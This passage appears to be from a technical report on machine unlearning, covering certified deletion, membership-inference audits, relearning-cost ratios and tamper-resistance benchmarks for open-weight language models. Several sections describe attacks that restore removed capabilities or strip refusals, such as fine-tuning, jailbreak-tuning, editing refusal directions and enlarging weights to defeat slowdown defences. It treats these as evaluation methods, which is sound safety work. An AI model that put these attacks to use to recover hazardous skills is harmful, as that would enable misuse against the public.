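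The paper's method reaches this limit when the number of representations is finite and each group's probabilities match the others' in some order. If women had codes 1 and 2 in equal numbers but 90% of men had code 3, the system couldn't pair each code with one of equal probability. It could still hide the applicant's sex, but only by mixing some codes at random, which would lose more information. Older methods that hide a concept only from linear classifiers preserve more information, but a non-linear classifier can often recover the concept.

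These results are useful for someone who publishes a fixed set of representations, but they don't apply when someone has the weights and can bypass the erasing step or retrain the layers before it. A capability is also harder to describe than an applicant's sex, which is a label with a few possible values. Even if a representation reveals nothing about the right answers, training may restore them quickly, as the model with a single weight showed.

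### Being close to the reference on average

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, take a different approach, which corrects a model's outputs directly. They build two simple statistical models, one of all the data and one of the retained data only. The difference between their predictions estimates how retraining would change the original model:

log(new output) = log(original output) + η × (log(retained-data prediction) − log(full-data prediction)) + constant.

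η sets the strength of the correction, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of showing a cat and a 20% chance of showing a dog. The simple model of all the data puts the chance of a cat at 60%, and the one based on retained data puts it at 30%. With η = 1, the correction lowers the classifier's estimate for a cat from 80% to about 53%.

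Dine and Furon prove that such corrections don't increase the average distance from the ideal retrained classifier if two conditions hold. The correction must stay below a limit that their algorithm estimates, and the retained-data model must be closer to the ideal than the full-data model is. A developer can check only part of the second condition without the ideal classifier. When that check fails, the algorithm leaves the original model unchanged. They also give an upper limit on the remaining distance, and this limit depends partly on the errors of the two simple models. In experiments with four kinds of classifier, the method came closer to the retrained model than the alternatives did.

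The guarantee is an average over inputs, so it is poorly suited to rare dangers. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 concerns a dangerous skill, and the model's answers to such prompts differ from the reference's by a very large distance of 10. Those answers would add only 0.0001 to the average. A developer could evaluate the guarantee on dangerous prompts alone, but would need to identify them first.

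Matching outputs also doesn't establish what the weights contain. A September 2026 paper, also titled *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, gives separate limits for the information about a concept in a model's answers and in its hidden layers. The amount in the answers can become very small while the amount in the hidden layers stays above a positive minimum, which depends on a different part of the model.

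### Promises about named tasks and attacks

A developer can avoid the question of training data by stating the result it wants. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines success in these terms:

- After the strongest attack within a stated budget, the model's score on the target tasks stays at or below τ, in every format tested and at the numerical precision people will use.
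- The change costs the model at most ε of its other abilities.

This ε is a loss of performance, unrelated to the ε in differential privacy. The attacker has the weights and may fine-tune them or edit the directions in the model's activations that are linked to refusal. The paper used harmless targets, including 159 geography facts and the ability to program in Perl, on models with up to 8 billion weights.

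*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has a similar definition but counts an attack as successful only if the model also remains useful for ordinary tasks. Its reason is that an attacker who ruins the rest of the model may have taught it the skill afresh instead of recovering what was there. That condition makes sense for measuring what the weights contain, but it is a bad rule for preventing misuse, since someone who wants a tool for attacking networks may not care whether it can do anything else.

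These definitions fit a safety team's goal better than closeness to retraining does, because they cover a skill whatever its source and allow a model to be more resistant than the reference. But to prove that a model meets one of them, a developer would need an upper limit on the success of every attack in the stated class, including attacks that nobody has invented.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change the structure of a model's weights that provably slows common kinds of fine-tuning, as long as the attacker doesn't try to get around the change. The paper also proves that an attacker who knows enough can defeat this method and a broad class of similar ones, restoring fast training by making the model larger. The increase in size is only linear, so it may not be much of an obstacle. A guarantee that excludes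 this attacker might still help against careless or accidental retraining, but it would be misleading to present it as protection against a determined thief.

The budget also needs an upper limit, because no change to the released weights can stop an attacker with enough data and computing power from training a capable model from scratch.

### What a developer can honestly promise

A developer can already promise that it trained a model, or the core of one, without a particular set of documents. The proof follows from the training procedure, though outsiders need to check that the developer followed it. Differential privacy can limit the influence of short pieces of text on a language model, but it leaves the model knowing considerably less. Developers can certify deletion from smaller models, and they can give guarantees about an image classifier's average outputs if the assumptions hold.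 Nobody has a proof that a dangerous capability is hard to rebuild in a large language model.

The most plausible way to get part of such a guarantee is to combine a certificate with experiments on the reference model. If the best attack on the reference with 10 million tokens succeeded 1% of the time, a certificate with ε = 1 would limit the success rate on the unlearned model to 2.7%, plus δ. The 1% would still be an estimate, and someone might find a better attack. The developer would also have to train a reference or accept a substitute, and if it trained one, it could release that model instead of unlearning. The combination makes most sense when a developer trains one reference to learn about many similar deletions. A proof against a precisely limited class of attacks is also possible in principle, without any reference.

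Some of the other promises are self-contradictory, so more research can't deliver them. A model can't be certifiably close to the reference model and also reliably resist attacks that always work on the reference model. A developer can't hide the effect of every possible set of a million documents and keep the skills that depend on a million documents. If a model can still learn new subjects from prompts and further training, no developer can promise that an attacker will never be able to restore a forbidden subject, whatever the attacker supplies. The claim "The model has forgotten how to hack" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies either the deleted data or the tasks and the attacker's budget.

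## How to measure the risk that a removed capability can be rebuilt

Nobody can yet prove that a dangerous capability is hard to rebuild in a large language model, so developers have to attack their own models and measure how much of the capability returns. The results are hard to interpret without a comparison. If a model answers 60% of the questions after an attack, the attack may have recovered hidden knowledge or taught the subject from scratch, or the model may be guessing well. Privacy researchers face the same problem with training records, and some of their measures can be adapted.

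### What an attacker gains from the model

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, imagine an attacker who has a model's weights and knows the training algorithm and every training record except one. Few real attackers know this much, but a defence that works against this one also works against weaker ones. Let Z be the missing record, θ the weights, and R(θ) the attacker's reconstruction. The attacker starts with some idea of which values of Z are likely. A training method has reconstruction robustness with parameters η and γ if, for every attack R and every possible set of other records,

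P(the error between Z and R(θ) is at most η) ≤ γ.

The parameter η sets how close a reconstruction must come to count as a success, and γ is the highest success rate any attack can have. Balle and colleagues treat the choice of η as a policy question that depends on how much leakage would cause significant harm. If a photograph shows a car, for example, recovering the number plate may be harmful even if the attacker gets the background wrong.

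The baseline, κ, is the success rate of the best guess made without the model. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy and δ is zero, γ is at most κ × e^ε. Suppose the attacker needs four unknown digits of a number plate, so κ is 1 in 10,000. With ε = 4, e^ε is about 55, and no attack can succeed more than about 0.55% of the time. But if the attacker has already narrowed the plate down to two possibilities, κ is 1/2 and the limit is useless because it is far above 100%. A weak privacy guarantee can therefore prevent someone from recovering a detailed record but still let them confirm a suspicion.

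Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, found tighter limits by analysing the noise in private training directly instead of starting from ε. They consider every set of training results that would have a probability of at most κ without the missing record, and calculate the highest probability any of these sets could have with the record included. If every training step uses all the data, their result gives

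γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

where T is the number of steps, σ is the size of the noise relative to the most that one record can change a step, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ten equally likely candidates, 100 steps and σ = 10.9, this is Φ(−1.28 + 0.92), or about 36%. These settings correspond to an ε of about 4, for which the simpler formula gives a useless limit of 546%.

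Hayes and colleagues then varied how much of the data each step used, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4. Raising each record's chance of being used in a step from 1% to 99% raised the limit on attack success from about 20% to about 35%, and their best attack's success rate from about 15% to about 32%. Two models with the same ε can therefore carry quite different risks. The attacks also came close to the limits, so better attacks could not succeed much more often.

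### Why average scores mislead

A membership test for unlearning checks whether an attacker can distinguish an unlearned example from one the model never saw. If unlearning worked perfectly, the attacker would be right half the time. Researchers often apply one rule to every example, such as a cutoff for the model's confidence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, show that this makes unlearning look safer than it is. Some made-up figures for a model's confidence in the right answer illustrate the problem:

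| Picture | If the model never saw it | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 90% | 80% |
| Cat in odd lighting | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

The averages are the same, but in both cases an attacker who knows what to expect for each picture can tell that the model once trained on it.

In their test, U-LiRA, the attacker estimates these expectations by training many similar models. For each example, some models learn and then unlearn it, and others are trained without it. The attacker converts each model's confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), fits a bell curve to each group's values, and compares the heights of the two curves at the value from the model under attack. If the height is 0.35 for the unlearned group and 0.13 for the other, and both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model unlearned the example is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.13), or about 73%.

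Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers and ran unlearning on each one 40 times, with a different forget set of 200 pictures each time. Without unlearning, U-LiRA and a simpler attack were both right over 78% of the time. The best unlearning methods reduced the simpler attack's accuracy to below 55%, but U-LiRA still beat the 50% expected from guessing by two to three times as much as the simpler attack did. So if the simpler attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58 to 62%. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the simpler attack, which needs less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods.

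Every method also made some of the forgotten pictures easier to detect than before. One method did the same to nearly 70% of the pictures the model was supposed to keep.

The results were worse for PaLM 2, a Google language model. The team fine-tuned it on 1,300 examples and tried to make it unlearn a hundred at a time. When they did this by training it further on the other examples, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for private details and for false answers. Random strings were hard to detect after two passes of unlearning, but after ten passes they were as easy to detect as at the start, because the model had become so bad at predicting them that they stood out. The experiment took 2,400 models, which would be impossible if each had to be pretrained separately. U-LiRA also compares only forgotten examples with unseen ones. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes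 a test that identifies retained examples too, though it measures risk for groups rather than for each example.

Averages can hide a dangerous skill in the same way. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would get 25. It might know a little about every topic, or it might know the answers to all seven questions about one technique and guess the rest. Only in the second case would it be much use to someone who wants that technique, so developers should report recovery for each topic as well as overall.

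### Recovery curves and relearning cost

Tests of a model's answers can also miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Tiwary and colleagues put an answer filter in front of a model that still contained the deleted data. With every unlearning method they tried, the filter matched a retrained model on tests for traces of deletion. To measure how easily someone could rebuild a capability, a developer has to try retraining the weights.

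The developer first chooses the level of performance that matters, which corresponds to η. This might be the original model's score, or the level at which experts think the model would really help an attacker. The developer then attacks the altered model, the original, and a retrained or filtered reference model that never learned the capability. The attacks should vary in method, learning rate, and the kind and amount of data. For each model, the developer plots the best performance against the amount of data and, separately, against the amount of compute. The original model's curve helps show how much of the improvement comes from the training itself, for example from learning the format of the test.

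The relearning cost C(s) is the least data or computing that any of the attacks needed to reach level s. Dividing the altered model's cost by the reference's gives the normalized relearning cost:

R(s) = C_altered(s) / C_reference(s).

In the gradient-masking experiment, Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million biology tokens to restore the capability after RMU and 92 million to teach it to a strictly filtered model. The RMU model therefore needed about a seventh as much biology text (a ratio of 13/92, or 0.14). The attack mixed in an equal amount of other text, which doesn't affect the ratio. The table adds other results, including Glarou and Jaggi's for models with 1.03 billion weights. Amounts are in millions of tokens of biology or medical text.

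| Altered model | Subject | Its cost | Filtered reference's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Biology | 13 | 92 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | Biology | 85 | 92 | 0.92 |
| Selective gradient masking | Biology | 92 | 92 | 1.00 |
| Filter, then RMU | Medicine | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.47 |
| DETER | Medicine | 2.09 | 0.10 | 20.4 |

A ratio below 1 means the altered model gives the attacker a head start over the reference. If it is far below 1, as for RMU, much of what supported the capability is probably still in the weights. A ratio of 0.92 is harder to interpret, because the difference is only 25 training steps out of 350.

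We would expect removal to give a ratio of 1, but the result applies only to that level of performance and those attacks. The masked model was harder to retrain than the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps, and both reached the final level at the same time. The ratio would therefore have been above 1 at some lower levels, so it is better to report it for several.

If the ratio is well above 1, the altered model is harder to teach than one that never learned the subject. Deleting knowledge wouldn't normally have this effect, so the developer has probably added an obstacle or damaged the model. When Glarou and Jaggi used RMU on models they had already filtered, the ratio was between 1.34 and 1.47 at all four sizes. An obstacle may fail against a different attack. A damaged model may be slow to learn anything, so the developer could check for damage by teaching the altered and reference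 models an unrelated subject and comparing how much training each needs.

The ratio can also be high even when rebuilding the capability takes little text. Undoing DETER took only 0.010% as much text as the model had seen in pretraining. Developers should therefore publish the amount of text along with the ratio. They should also describe the reference, because a filter that misses much of the subject makes the reference easier to teach, which raises the ratio.

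Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use the whole recovery curve instead of a single level. They add up how far the model's error remains above its eventual minimum at each step of retraining. Suppose one model's excess error over five measurements is 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and another's is 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Both reach 0.2 at the fourth measurement, but the totals are 1.7 and 2.3, so the second model resisted relearning more.

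This measure includes information that a single threshold leaves out, but it doesn't compare the model with a reference, so a model that starts with a very large error can score well simply because it is badly damaged. Tran and Woo also prove an upper limit on the total for convex losses, which ordinary neural networks don't have. Even where the limit applies, it shows only the most resistance a model could have. A safety guarantee would require a lower limit, and the only one they prove is zero.

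### Two measures adapted from the census

The dispute over the 2010 census suggests two further measures for models. Both are proposals rather than established tests.

The leave-one-out baseline estimates what an attacker could infer about someone without that person's record. Held-out facts could serve a similar purpose for a model. The developer would retrain the altered model on some facts about the subject and test it on others, as Deeb and Roger did, then do the same with the reference model. If the altered model answered 60% of the held-out questions correctly and the reference model 35%, the 25-point difference would estimate how much hidden knowledge the attack had recovered.

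Like Deeb and Roger's test, this comparison needs facts that are independent of one another. Otherwise the models can infer some facts from others, which will raise both scores, and the altered model may be better at this. Knowing facts about software flaws is also different from being able to break into a network. The census baseline leaves out only one person, but the reference model lacks a whole subject, so it may also be worse at related subjects.

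Solution variability measures how much two census reconstructions that fit the same tables can differ. For a model, the developer could try to recover the capability several times, using different training facts, random seeds and methods, then check how often the recovered models give the same answer to a held-out question. If eight out of ten models gave one answer and the other two each gave a different one, 28 of the 45 pairs would agree, or 62%. An attacker could calculate this agreement rate without knowing the right answer.

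Agreement among recoveries is much weaker evidence than agreement among census reconstructions, where a solver could prove that no valid reconstruction differed by more than a certain amount. Ten matching recoveries can't rule out that an eleventh would differ. They also all start from the same weights, so they may repeat the same mistake. Recoveries from a reference model that never learned the subject might agree too, if one wrong answer sounds particularly plausible, so the developer should also measure agreement among those. Disagreement wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because all the attacks might have been too weak.

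### How the choice of attack changes the result

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences that were meant to survive fine-tuning. They found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or prompt format, could make the protection fail. A developer who tests a defence with one fixed attack setup may therefore be measuring only how well it resists that setup.

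Testers are much more likely to break a defence if they try many attack settings. Suppose each setting has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. A tester who tries one setting will probably conclude that the defence works, but trying 40 gives a 98.5% chance of breaking it. Real settings aren't independent, so the increase would be smaller.

Using different kinds of attack also helps. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Zora Che and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks through prompts with attacks that change a model's weights or internal activations. It reports that even defences designed to resist such changes were easy to undo. The success of the tampering attacks also helped predict the success of prompt attacks, and usually overestimated it. Tampering tests are therefore useful even for a model that the public can only query, since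 they may reveal a weakness before anyone finds the prompt that exploits it.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to standardise such tests. It ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each pairing. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. It excluded attacks that reduced the model's score on a general exam by more than 10%.

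At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences, using weights that the defences' developers had released. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples of successful jailbreaks. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result under outside testing was several hundred.

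These results concern refusals, so they don't show how well removal works. Hossain and colleagues say their software can also test models that lack the knowledge, but they did not focus on such models. A benchmark for removal would also need a reference model and questions about the missing subject.

### Why a test can show only a minimum risk

If 100 attempts with the same method all fail, that method's true success rate is probably below 3%, but this sets no limit on how often a different method would succeed. Apart from sampling error, the success rate of the best method tested is therefore a lower bound on the risk, because an attacker can use that method and may have a better one.

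For the same reason, the measured amount of training needed to relearn a capability is an upper bound on the true minimum. If the most efficient known attack needs 92 million tokens, the minimum is 92 million or fewer. New training methods or better data may reduce the known figure after release.

The normalized relearning cost, by contrast, can be wrong in either direction, because both token counts in the ratio may be too high. Suppose someone found a way to teach the strictly filtered model biology with 20 million tokens instead of 92 million, but the method didn't help with the RMU model. The ratio would rise from 0.14 to 0.65, although the RMU model had not become any safer. This is a realistic concern, because Rosati and colleagues made a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model learn much faster by rescaling its weights. A developer should therefore put as much effort into attacking the reference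 model as into attacking the altered one.

### The attackers that regulators have in mind

Data protection regulators also have to decide how hard an imagined attacker will try. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office uses a motivated intruder test to judge whether data are anonymous. The intruder starts with no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. They are reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people for information. The office doesn't normally assume they have specialist skills such as hacking, or will commit a crime such as burglary.

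This attacker is much weaker than the one Balle and colleagues imagine, who knows every record but one. The test represents everyday risk realistically, but it fits open-weight models less well. Fine-tuning may once have counted as a specialist skill, but Hossain and colleagues note that cheaper methods are making it more accessible. The test also assumes ordinary curiosity, whereas someone who wants a weapon may well break the law, and a state may have both experts and money.

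In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, decided that AI models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous and that authorities should judge them case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are both insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They can look at how well the developer tested the model against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction.

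The opinion covers both weights and queries, so it demands more than a check of a model's ordinary answers. But it sets no numerical limit for "insignificant". It also concerns personal data rather than dangerous skills, and a model that contains no personal data could still help someone break into a network.

Some regulators use numerical thresholds for releasing data. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a re-identification risk of 0.09, or about 1 in 11. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026) offer a way to attach a statistical guarantee to such decisions. They run an attacker on documents whose subjects they know, and record the total probability the attacker gives to the true person and everyone it ranks above them. With 99 such documents and a confidence level of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest total. For a new document, they list every candidate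 whose total, calculated the same way, is no higher than the cutoff. The list will include the true person at least 90% of the time if the new document is like the others and the person is among the candidates.

If the list has only three names, the organisation can remove more details or withhold the document. But the 90% is an average over documents and holds only for the attacker tested. A new prompt or a stronger language model requires recalibration, and a better attacker might reduce the list from three names to one.

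A developer could state the risk of rebuilding a capability in a similar way for several specified attackers, such as an amateur with a single graphics processor and free online texts, or a funded team with its own experts and data. For each, the developer would publish the budget, the attacks it tried, the best performance those attacks reached, and what the same budget achieved with the reference. A regulator could then decide which attackers matter and how much help is too much, as Balle and colleagues propose for the choice of η.
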